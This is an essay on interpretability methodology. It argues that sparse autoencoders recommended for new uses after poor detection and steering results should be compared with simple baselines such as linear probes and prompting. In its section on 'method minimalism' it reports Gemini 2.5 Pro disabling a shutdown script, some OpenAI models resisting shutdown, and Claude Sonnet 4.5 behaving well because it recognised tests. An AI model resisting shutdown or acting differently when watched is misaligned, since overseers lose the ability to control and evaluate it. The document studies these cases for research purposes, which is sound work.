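# Requiring repurposed alignment methods to beat baselines at their new task

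## Sparse autoencoders and the move to new uses after poor results

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and to check whether they do. Researchers usually build a method for one task. When it does that task badly, its proponents sometimes recommend it for a different one. Such a recommendation is a *repurposing claim*. It may well be right, since many tools turn out to be good at something their makers never planned. But it needs its own test, and the natural test is to compare the method on the new task with a *baseline*, an alternative method for the same task.

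The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a well-documented case. It is a technique from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings, and much of that field's effort went into SAEs from 2023 on. In 2025, SAEs did worse than much simpler methods in several tests, and a leading team cut back its work on them. A group of academics replied that researchers had been testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task.

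### Activations, linear probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept often corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in that space, and the point lies further along that direction when the text relates to the concept.

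A *linear probe* uses this to detect a concept. A researcher collects texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, records the activations x for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for the first group and low for the second. Training takes little computation, but it requires labelled examples, so the researcher must already know which concept to look for.

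In *steering*, a researcher changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it generates text. This shifts the output towards the concept the direction represents, and subtracting the multiple shifts it away.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE starts without labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a *latent*, with a direction of its own and a value that varies from token to token. In the form that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used at the AI company Anthropic, an encoder first turns the activations x into latent values f:

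f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latent values, where the columns of the matrix D are the latents' directions:

x̂ = Df + b

Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total activation of the latents at a rate λ that the researcher sets. Without this penalty, the network could reconstruct x using thousands of latents at once, and researchers would learn little from the result.

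A toy example shows the trade-off between squared error and the penalty. Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector b is zero, the rows of E are (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and c is (0, 0, −0.2). For the activation x = (3, 4), the encoder computes −1, −2 and 4.8, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 4.8. The decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), which has a squared error of 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.48 and the loss is 0.52. Using the first two latents at values 3 and 4 would reconstruct x exactly, but the penalty would bring the loss to 0.7. Training therefore favours the approximate reconstruction with one latent over the exact one with two.

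Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons. Later designs changed the penalty. Some keep only the k largest latent values and set the rest to zero, while others penalize the number of active latents instead of the size of their values. For most users, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) recommends SAEs with about 262,000 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active on an average token.

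### How latents get their labels

Training produces numbers and directions but no names for the latents. To name a latent, researchers gather texts on which it is strongly active and ask a language model what those texts share that other texts lack. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a fuller version in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), in which the labelling model also sees texts that activate the latent moderately or weakly, and some that don't activate it at all. They then give the model only the label and a batch of new texts, and have it estimate how active the latent will be on each. The label's score is the correlation between these estimates and the true values.

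A label can fit a latent well when the latent is strongly active and poorly when it is weakly active. Bricken and colleagues studied one latent that responds to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 98% when the latent was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active. They also found that removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

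Templeton and colleagues (2024, reposted 2026) found the most famous latent when they trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They labelled it "Golden Gate Bridge", and Anthropic raised its value to make a chatbot that worked the bridge into all its answers. One reader objected in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that most of the latent's activity falls on text unrelated to the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. This matters a good deal if someone wants to use the latent as a detector, but less if the label is only a lead to follow up.

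### What SAEs were first for

The early case for SAEs started from the observation that individual neurons tend to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron described by Bricken and colleagues responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The suspected cause was *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reasoned that, if so, searching for directions that reconstruct the activations sparsely might recover the concepts the network uses.

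Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would make it possible, among other things, to monitor a network for a specific feature and to change its behaviour predictably by changing feature values. Detection and steering were therefore among the original purposes of SAEs, not uses that critics introduced later.

Some researchers even hoped to build a complete dictionary and check every entry for safety. The essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traced that strategy to earlier interpretability writing and questioned its assumption that a model's workings consist entirely of such features. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous ways to tell whether the features captured the model's computations.

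Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, later described the original goals for SAEs in an exchange on X, which the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied to LessWrong. SAEs were supposed to find "unknown unknowns", represent them crisply, and ideally decompose the model completely. Nanda thought the first goal was still promising, but "a weaker claim alone". This makes "repurposing" a slightly inexact word, since discovery was one of the goals from the start and only later became the whole argument for SAEs.

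### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

By early 2025 the DeepMind team had put a lot of work into SAEs but could not directly measure how good they were, because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare an SAE's dictionary with. Smith and colleagues instead tested them indirectly, reasoning that if SAEs were a real advance, they should help with some task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and compete with well-implemented baselines on it. Ideally SAEs would beat the baseline, but coming close with a substantially different method would also count in their favour.

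The task was to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, and especially to keep detecting them when the kind of prompt changes. The team expected SAEs to do better at this because a linear probe on the full activations can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training texts. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less able to do so.

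The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety-testing dataset, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They also put harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The shifted test set instead took its prompts from AdvBench (more harmful requests), a set of harmless prompts that models often wrongly refuse, and an internal chat dataset. It used two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that were not in the training data. There were 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 shifted test prompts. The probes took their input from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters.

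The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. Smith and colleagues measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The probe reached 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted set.

Probes built on the SAE did worse, in a way that went against the prediction:

- A probe on the single best latent could not even fit the training set.
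- A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but lost noticeably more than the linear probe on the shifted set, where it was supposed to shine.
- A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂, in place of the real activations, scored 0.048 lower on the shifted set. On the training set the difference was below 0.001. The SAE had thrown away information that mattered mostly when the prompts changed.

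The team worried that the comparison was unfair because the original SAEs had been trained on general text rather than conversations. They finetuned the SAEs on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chat data did no better.

The experiment understates the usefulness of SAEs in one respect. While inspecting the latents that best separated the two groups, the team found one that responded to question marks. Only the Alpaca prompts contained questions, so a probe could score well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and similar artefacts from the data before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe as much as the SAE-based method. Smith and colleagues doubted they would have caught the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had inspected the data manually, but they noted that simpler methods had found such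 artefacts elsewhere.

It is not clear why the SAE probes lost. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a probe built on a perfect dictionary would do poorly. The SAE may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or the accidental cues may have had latents as clean as those for the real ones, so that sparsity did not favor either. The team guessed that the cause was a mixture of these. Marks objected on X that the experiment did not test the quality of SAEs at all, because even a flawless decomposition might give sparse probes no advantage on shifted data. Nanda answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that he would have been content with a result slightly below the linear probe's. The large gap suggested to him that SAEs had not found the right concept, whatever the reason. Marks has a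 point about how well the experiment tests SAEs as a theory of the model's concepts, but the result still shows which tool to use for this task.

Smith and colleagues announced that they would deprioritise fundamental SAE research for the time being. They called the probing result disheartening but not enough to justify the decision by itself. The accumulation of similar results and the scarcity of convincing successes persuaded them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had reported such results on detection, and the AxBench benchmark on steering, among others. The team turned towards model diffing (finding systematic differences between two models), deliberately deceptive test models and models that reason at length before answering. It did not declare SAEs useless, and in December 2025 it still released the large Gemma Scope 2 collection for others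 to use.

Around the same time, the team looked back on the episode in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They now described SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but advised researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it instead.

### Known concepts as inputs, unknown concepts as outputs

In June 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues at Cornell and Berkeley made a similar but more general argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which proposed a way to reconcile the bad results with the continuing enthusiasm. They observed that SAEs had failed on tasks where the concept is an input and succeeded on tasks where it is an output. In the first kind of task, the concept is fixed before the work begins, as when somebody asks whether a text mentions dogs, or wants to make a model less sycophantic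 or remove its knowledge of bioweapons. In the second kind, the researcher is looking for the concept, as when they have thousands of news headlines with engagement figures and ask what the popular ones have in common.

Peng and colleagues also offered reasons for the pattern. An SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original activations, which handicaps it as a detector, and DeepMind's results from a probe on reconstructions support this. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train language models to follow instructions. SAEs are better suited to producing a list of candidate concepts. There are far too many possible concepts to try one by one, and an SAE narrows them to a list that is short enough to search but still specific.

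They also argued that errors in a latent's label matter less for discovery than for detection. A detector built on a somewhat wrong label gives wrong answers, but a hypothesis built on one ("headlines about protests get more clicks") can be checked independently against the data before anyone relies on it. This is a good reason to tolerate unreliable latents in discovery, but it gives SAEs no advantage over other sources of hypotheses, because the same check would weed out bad guesses from any method.

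For positive evidence the paper leaned on two lines of work. One was a method for generating hypotheses from text with SAEs, by the same five authors. The other was Anthropic's tracing of the internal steps by which a model completes a rhyme or a sum, which used a close relative of the SAE. From there Peng and colleagues went on to propose a wide range of further uses:

| Area | Questions proposed for SAEs |
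|---|---|
| Interpretability and explainability | Which plain-language concepts could serve as the inputs of a model that people can understand directly? Which concepts explain an existing model's predictions? |
| Fairness, auditing and safety | How do language models stereotype demographic groups? Which features do decision tools built on language models rely on? What undesirable behaviours do language models show? |
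| Social and health sciences | How has the language about immigration in Congress changed? Which symptoms in medical records predict outcomes? What information from hearings do judges use in bail decisions? What do accurate predictive models pick up that existing theories leave out? Do models behind scientific claims rely on illegitimate features? |

These are suggestions, and the list comes without experiments.

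The paper's claim shifted in the version revised for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The new title, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, drops the advice not to act on known concepts. In the abstract, "while SAEs may be less effective" at such tasks became "even if SAEs may be less effective", which concedes less. The distinction is no longer described as "cleanly" separating the failures from the successes. The wording on discovery grew stronger, with "powerful tools" becoming "especially powerful tools".

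Dropping "cleanly" was wise, because some cases sit awkwardly between the two groups. Marks described one in the LessWrong thread. Suppose a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies relies on gender, and the researcher knows this but has no data that would separate gender from profession. The concept is known, yet there is nothing to train a linear probe on. Marks and his co-authors had used SAE latents to remove the gender cue in exactly this setting. By the input and output rule this is a task for which SAEs should be a poor choice, and Marks considered it one of the more promising places for interpretability. (He also granted that simply deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on that dataset.)

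A larger difficulty is that an SAE is not necessarily the best way to find unknown concepts, even when a task calls for them. Spotting the question marks in DeepMind's data was a small discovery of this kind, and Kantamneni and colleagues got comparable results on similar problems without SAEs. Peng and colleagues could cite wins over prompting and topic models for hypothesis generation, but they had no such results for the proposals in the table. One commenter in the LessWrong thread agreed that SAEs could be useful for generating hypotheses but thought it unclear whether they were better at it than other techniques, especially those that need no access to a model's internals or no expensive training beforehand. An SAE trained on headlines will nearly always turn up some concept that nobody had thought of, but a language model asked to read the same headlines might do so too. The claim that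 SAEs are especially powerful at discovery therefore needs a baseline, and for most of the proposed uses it was still unclear what that baseline was.

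## What the comparison requirement says and the arguments for and against it

In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda made the same distinction between known and unknown concepts and called SAEs "actually pretty great" for the unknown ones. He named steering vectors and linear probes as methods that beat SAEs at known concepts, but he didn't name any method that SAEs had beaten at discovering unknown ones, which is the gap the comparison requirement addresses.

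Under the comparison requirement, anyone who recommends a method for a new task after it failed at its original one should show, in a fair comparison, that it does better on the new task than the best simple alternative. Until somebody shows this, the recommendation is a hypothesis. The best simple alternative is the strongest familiar method that needs few resources, tuned as carefully as the method under test. The requirement applies only to recommendations. Researchers may still study a method that did worse than the alternative, and an untested use may still turn out to be a good one.

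Researchers have made similar demands of interpretability in general. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded from their probing work that interpretability methods have to be evaluated against strong baselines on downstream tasks, meaning tasks whose goal doesn't mention interpretability. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. They want to know how much a method adds to what prompting or finetuning already achieves. There is more reason to ask this about a repurposed method because of what happened at its first task.

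### Why a new use needs its own comparison

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Failure at the original task removes much of the old reason to expect the method to be useful.
2. A method can get results on a new task without having any advantage over other methods.
3. People choosing a method need to know how it differs from the best alternative.
4. People who look for a new task after a failure usually pick it from many candidates, so some of the successes they report will be luck.

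The old reason for expecting SAEs to work was the hope that the dictionary contained the model's own concepts, which should have made SAEs good at detection, steering and discovery alike. Smith and colleagues wrote that the best justification for the large investment in SAEs was this kind of hope, that they would transform everything else in interpretability. Supporters can't rely on that hope in the same way after the poor results on detection. But a method may fail at its first task for a reason that matters only there. Peng and colleagues argued, for example, that lost information hurts a detector more than it hurts a list of ideas. If they are right, part of the old case still holds, and the failure should lower expectations, but not to zero.

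Getting results is weak evidence that a method works, because bad methods get results too. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (Marks, 2025) gives the example of saliency maps, images that are supposed to show which parts of a picture mattered to a network's classification. For a photograph of a bird, the map seemed to pick out the silhouette, the eye and the beak. But when researchers applied the technique to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, the maps looked just as convincing. The technique was probably doing little more than finding edges. Marks adds in a footnote that Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard professor, told him of researchers who had used saliency maps to notice labels written inside some of their images. That would be a small example of repurposing, but it is unclear whether the maps were needed, since somebody might have spotted the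 labels by looking through the images.

An invented example shows why the difference from the best alternative matters. Suppose an auditor with a tool answers 60% of a set of questions about a model correctly, and an auditor with no tool answers 35%. The tool appears to add 25 percentage points. But an auditor who puts the same questions to a language model gets 58%, only 2 points less than with the tool. Both differences are real, but the smaller one matters more when deciding whether to use the tool, because an auditor without it could still ask a language model.

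Even the 2 points may be luck. If each method answered a separate set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error in it) would be

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 points. It would take some 4,800 questions per method before a difference of 2 points amounted to two standard errors. The 25 points, on the other hand, come to five standard errors with only 200 questions. A study without the simple alternative could therefore report a highly significant result and tell the auditor almost nothing about which method to use.

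Arithmetic also supports the premise about luck. Suppose a team tries a method on ten new tasks, the method has no advantage on any of them, and each test has a 5% chance of showing one by accident. The chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty tasks it is 64%. A false win can be published without anyone cheating, if the team writes up only the win or if ten teams try one task each and only the lucky one publishes. If the team repeats each winning test on fresh data, the chance that any of the ten tasks produces a false win both times is about 2.5%.

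An earlier failure makes this problem worse. Suppose a test detects a real advantage 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If the method is better on five of the ten tasks, we would expect 4 true wins and 0.25 false ones, so about 6% of the wins would be false. If it is better on only one, we would expect 0.8 true wins and 0.45 false ones, so 36% would be false. Readers who lower their estimate from five in ten to one in ten after the earlier failure should therefore trust the same published win much less.

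### What makes a comparison fair

Marks asks interpretability researchers to beat other methods "in a fair fight". He imagines a technique for making a model more honest that reads the model's activations and uses some data about honesty. Its rivals should then include telling the model to be honest, putting the honesty data into the prompt as examples, and finetuning the model on that data. The general idea is that a rival may use whatever the technique uses. Spelled out, and with costs and scoring added, it comes to six conditions:

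- Both methods have the same access to the model. If one may read activations, so may the other.
- Both get the same labels. If a researcher picks SAE latents with the help of 1,000 labelled texts, the linear probe trains on those 1,000 texts.
- Both get the same tuning effort, including the hours people spend on prompts.
- The scores come from held-out data, which neither the methods nor the people tuning them have seen.
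- The costs are total costs. For an SAE they include training it and labelling its latents.
- The researchers choose the measure of success before they see the results.

Equal tuning is hard to achieve because researchers know their own method best and have more reason to improve it. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind worked against this tendency in their experiment on harmful intent. Besides training SAEs on chat data, they tried resetting some latents before finetuning, mixed the probing prompts into the SAE's training data, and compared two ways of selecting latents. The SAE probes still did worse than the linear probe. The result is more informative because these efforts make it harder to attribute to neglect of the SAE probes.

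When training costs are counted, the result of a comparison can depend on how many questions the method is used for. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an SAE costs $50,000 to train and $10 per question afterwards, while a careful series of prompts costs $60 per question. The SAE becomes cheaper after 1,000 questions. For a single audit with 100 questions, the SAE costs $51,000 and the prompts cost $6,000. Users of published SAE collections such as Gemma Scope 2 avoid the training cost, but only for the models those collections cover.

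The DeepMind team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later admitted that the team had learned little in that time about whether SAEs were a path to interpretable activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

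Marks also requires researchers to compare their method with the best baseline that exists, not merely the best one they know. He learned this from SHIFT, his team's technique for removing the gender cue from the profession classifier. The team had compared SHIFT with the only reasonable baseline they could think of, and had missed that deleting gendered words works about as well. Deletion would obviously fail on many similar tasks, but Marks doesn't dismiss it, because SHIFT might fail on them too. Until somebody finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds, he will worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion".

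A comparison can also be fair to both methods but too lenient. Marks distinguishes a fair comparison from a "no-holds-barred" one, in which researchers may also collect new data. For the profession classifier, someone could generate biographies of male nurses and female professors, and he expects SHIFT to lose to that approach. One commenter replying to Marks on LessWrong doubted that such data would often be scarce in practice if people put as much effort into creating it as into interpretability.

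Marks thinks a fair fight is usually enough to validate an insight. People choosing a tool need the no-holds-barred result, unless the restriction also applies to them, as it sometimes does. Marks's *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* describes a case where all the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others from a second, so a classifier learns to recognise the hospital. Getting better data might require moving sick patients.

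### Passed, tied, failed and untested

A proposed use can receive one of four verdicts. Three correspond to the possible results of a comparison of this kind, and the fourth covers the many proposed uses that have had no such comparison.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Passed | In a fair comparison, the method did better than the best simple alternative by more than chance would explain, or did equally well at clearly lower total cost. |
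| Tied | The difference was small enough to be chance, or the winner changed from one dataset or measure to the next. |
| Failed | The best simple alternative did clearly better. |
| Untested | Nobody has compared the method with a suitable alternative on this task. |

A repurposed method's new use remains untested if the method has only beaten no tool, another SAE or a prompt written in five minutes. If it ties with a baseline, whichever of the two needs fewer resources and is more familiar is usually the better choice. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that a tie can still be encouraging when the repurposed method works very differently from the baseline.

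Each verdict applies to one method on one task, and it can change when someone thinks of a better baseline. SHIFT would have passed when Marks and his co-authors first published it, but since the discovery about gendered words, it is tied with a baseline.

### Simple methods first, and progress measured on proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues use the same reasoning to advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and to build something more complicated only when those fall short. They call this approach "method minimalism".

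Its main example is an investigation of why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being switched off. The model was working through maths problems in a computer terminal and was told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow. When they added that shutdown took absolute precedence, it complied every time. They stopped there, without using any white-box method. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

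The other half of the advice is to measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which are objective tasks that researchers can attempt now and that track a more distant goal. If the goal is to uncover hidden aims in future models, a proxy task might be to find an aim that colleagues have trained into a current model. Nanda and colleagues suggest checking the choice of task by asking whether success at it would change your mind about whether you had got closer to the goal.

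They also report a case where such a task contradicted their expectations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, but largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Nanda and colleagues write that when they were working on SAEs, they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier. This supports requiring a test even when the argument for a new use is plausible, because experts can be wrong about where their own method will help.

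### Open-ended discovery and the freedom to explore

The most natural objection, for SAEs in particular, is that there are no known answers to check discoveries against. If researchers don't know what they are looking for, they can hardly say beforehand what would count as finding it. In an exchange that Marks copied to LessWrong, Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire told Nanda that unsupervised learning was "the only way to actually learn something new".

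Researchers can, however, check what they find. They can give two methods the same texts and budget, have each produce twenty hypotheses, then mix the hypotheses, hide where they came from and test them on held-out data. Nanda and colleagues suggest further checks for claims about a model. For example, a researcher who understands why a model deceives should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops it. Counting confirmed hypotheses favours safe and obvious ones, and a single surprising finding may be worth more than ten dull ones, so somebody still has to judge how interesting the results are. Judges can do this without knowing which method produced each result.

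A related worry is that a fixed target hampers the search. Jack Lindsey leads the small Anthropic team behind the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began with curiosity about what would happen if they made the model believe it was in real use. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. This is compatible with the requirement, which doesn't restrict how people search. But the requirement conflicts slightly with the same post's advice that researchers may choose a proxy task afterwards to fit what they have found. Choosing the task afterwards is a sensible way to discover what a method can do, but it can also produce false wins. Repeating the test on fresh data once the task is fixed would address this.

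Nanda and colleagues make a distinction that might seem to exempt discovery from the requirement altogether. They separate contributions to method, which show how best to solve a type of problem, from contributions to understanding, which explain some phenomenon. They call comparison with baselines crucial for method, but for understanding they mostly ask for nontrivial predictions that survive a test. In one of their examples, researchers proposed that a model trained to reason at length mainly learns when to use behaviors, such as backtracking, that the original model already has. To test this, they generated text with the original model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers had reached the idea by measuring where the two models' predictions diverged. Because the contribution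 was the explanation, Nanda and colleagues saw no great need to compare that measurement with other ways of finding differences between models.

The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't help a repurposing claim, because "SAEs are good at discovery" is a claim about a method. Nanda and colleagues treat it that way too. They used SAEs to study how models recognise familiar people and places, and they say the finding mattered more as evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery than for what it revealed about hallucination. By their own rule, that kind of contribution needs a baseline. A scientist who finds something true with an SAE needs to compare SAEs with other methods only if they then recommend SAEs to others for finding such things.

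Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, warns against giving up on young research too soon. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, and that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption. He is therefore reluctant to dismiss whole areas and prefers to "proceed claim by claim". His examples show that dismissals can be badly wrong, but not how often, because few people remember the ideas that deserved to be dismissed. The requirement also goes claim by claim, since a method that fails a comparison is judged to have failed only at that use. Comparisons can even protect newcomers, because an unknown group that beats a good baseline has an argument that doesn't depend on its reputation.

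Information theory, which Potts also lists, comes up in Marks's defence of downstream applications. Marks imagines its inventor, Claude Shannon, explaining to the head of AT&T why his work deserves support. Shannon could say that the theory is interesting in itself, or that it helps with questions in information theory. Marks prefers a third answer, that it solves a problem nobody else can solve, even if it is a toy problem. One commenter disagreed, saying the theory proved useful far outside its original domain and that its elegance was the best way to predict this. The reply was that plenty of elegant mathematics has no use, so a first working application is better evidence than elegance.

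David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, answered Nanda's post at a workshop that same month with a story about Venetian glassmaking, published as *In Defense of Curiosity*. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights, so researchers should be free to follow their curiosity. Orgad and colleagues don't disagree, and argue only that the field should keep track of usefulness. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and that their own team is divided on how much of it there should be. They think the field already does too much of it because many researchers enjoy it most.

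*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the sharpest version of this criticism. It distinguishes between judging research by how well it helps people understand a model and judging it by how much it improves some measure of the model's behaviour. Interpretability research requires the extra work of studying a model's internals, but it then competes by the second standard with methods that don't require that work. The post predicts that, over time, only research that beats the baselines will survive, whether or not it taught anyone anything.

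The cost to users is real, so a comparison should include it. The prediction about the field is harder to answer, because a rule meant for recommendations could well spread to hiring and publication. At present, researchers seem to face more pressure to produce new methods than to show that those methods are useful. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability papers can be accepted for a new method without demonstrating a use for it. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

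### Methods that lose today but may still be needed

A method can do worse than a baseline on average and still find things the baseline misses. Nanda and colleagues count "decorrelated evidence", meaning evidence whose errors are independent of those from other methods, among the strengths of interpretability. Suppose prompting finds 58 of 100 planted faults and an SAE finds 50, including 20 that prompting missed. Together they find 78. This is a legitimate reason to keep the SAE, but it needs its own comparison, because a second round of different prompts would also find new faults. The SAE is a worthwhile addition if the second round brings the prompting total to 70, but not if it brings the total to 80 with the same resources.

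Another defence concerns future models. In the LessWrong thread, one person replying to Marks accepted that black-box methods can answer many questions today about why a model does something, but thought this might not last. Potts expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial, and would invest in interpretability now to prepare for that. Marks's *Principles* gives two cases where this might happen. Ordinary machine learning can usually fix a problem that is visible in a model's behaviour, but it struggles when the model knows something it won't reveal, or when a well-behaved model and a deceptive one act identically on every input researchers can construct.

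If simple baselines will work less well on future models, researchers can handicap them in a similar way now. For example, Nanda and colleagues say researchers can imitate studying a model too clever for people to judge by not looking at a current model's outputs and showing them only to a weaker model. Marks makes a similar suggestion for lie detection, which is to look for harder cases where simply asking the model fails. In all the work he knew of on telling whether a model takes a statement to be true, asking with a well-tuned prompt would have been a very strong baseline. A method that beats the baseline under such conditions has met the requirement only for those conditions, and how well they resemble the future is a matter of judgement. In some cases, such as deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words, Nanda and colleagues think it better to wait until suitable models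 exist.

### Gaming the proxy task

Any measure that people work hard to improve can become a worse guide to what it was meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss strategic deception entirely. They recommend that researchers regularly look for ways a proxy task could diverge from the real goal, and change the task when it does.

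A flawed task can mislead a comparison in either direction, since the simple baseline may be the method that exploits the flaw. In an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, teams had to find a hidden goal trained into a model, and they had access to a dataset that included the suspicious training documents. Nanda and colleagues point out that some solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate search by meaning, which they doubt would work on a real case. We may learn as little about a method from its failure on such a task as from its success on an easy one. Agreement across several tasks with different weaknesses is more convincing than a large margin on one.

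### What a strong baseline teaches

It isn't obvious what to conclude when a simple method matches or beats an SAE. Marks drew two lessons in his exchange with Nanda. The first is that the task was easier than people had thought, so the SAE's success at it is less impressive. The second is that interpretability beats other approaches on fewer tasks than people had thought, so the field as a whole matters less.

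Whether a loss to a baseline counts more against SAEs or against interpretability as a whole depends on the baseline. In the auditing game, searching the training data by meaning did well without any look inside the model, and Marks took this almost entirely as a point against interpretability in general. Kantamneni and colleagues matched SAEs at finding accidental cues by using linear probes, which are arguably an interpretability technique themselves, so that result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to another part of the same field. But Marks doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when it is used only as a classifier and nobody tries to learn anything from its direction. On that view, DeepMind's result on harmful intent should make people less optimistic about interpretability as a whole, not only about SAEs. Flaws in the SAEs themselves, such as poor reconstruction or latents with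 no clear meaning, count against SAEs alone.

Why SAEs lost affects what researchers should try next. A better dictionary might beat the baseline if SAEs lost because of their own flaws, but neither a better dictionary nor a different interpretability tool will help if the task never required looking inside the model.

Marks complained that the DeepMind experiment was a poor test of SAEs. In his view, it tested the more general idea that classifiers cope better with new kinds of data when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and he had already found the arguments for that idea rather weak. He suggested that a fairer test would let a person read the latents' labels and decide which ones the classifier may use. Another commenter in the thread argued that a linear probe trained on clean labels is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have defined, whereas an SAE may have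 found the model's own, slightly different version of it. Researchers could check this by using the SAE to predict what the model will do, for instance whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it.

These objections limit what the results show about SAEs. Probes on SAE latents failed at detecting harmful intent, but that doesn't show how well SAEs work when people choose the latents by meaning. SHIFT depends on people choosing latents this way, and it has so far tied with baselines.

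## Linear probes and prompting as alternatives for detection, steering and data cleaning

SAEs first disappointed at detection and steering, and the evidence on both goes well beyond DeepMind's experiment on harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection on 113 datasets, and a group at Stanford tested steering with hundreds of concepts. In response to the steering results, several later papers introduced better ways of choosing latents. Data cleaning is a newer use for SAEs. They have revealed real faults in datasets, but it is less clear that researchers needed an SAE to find those faults.

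### Detection on 113 datasets

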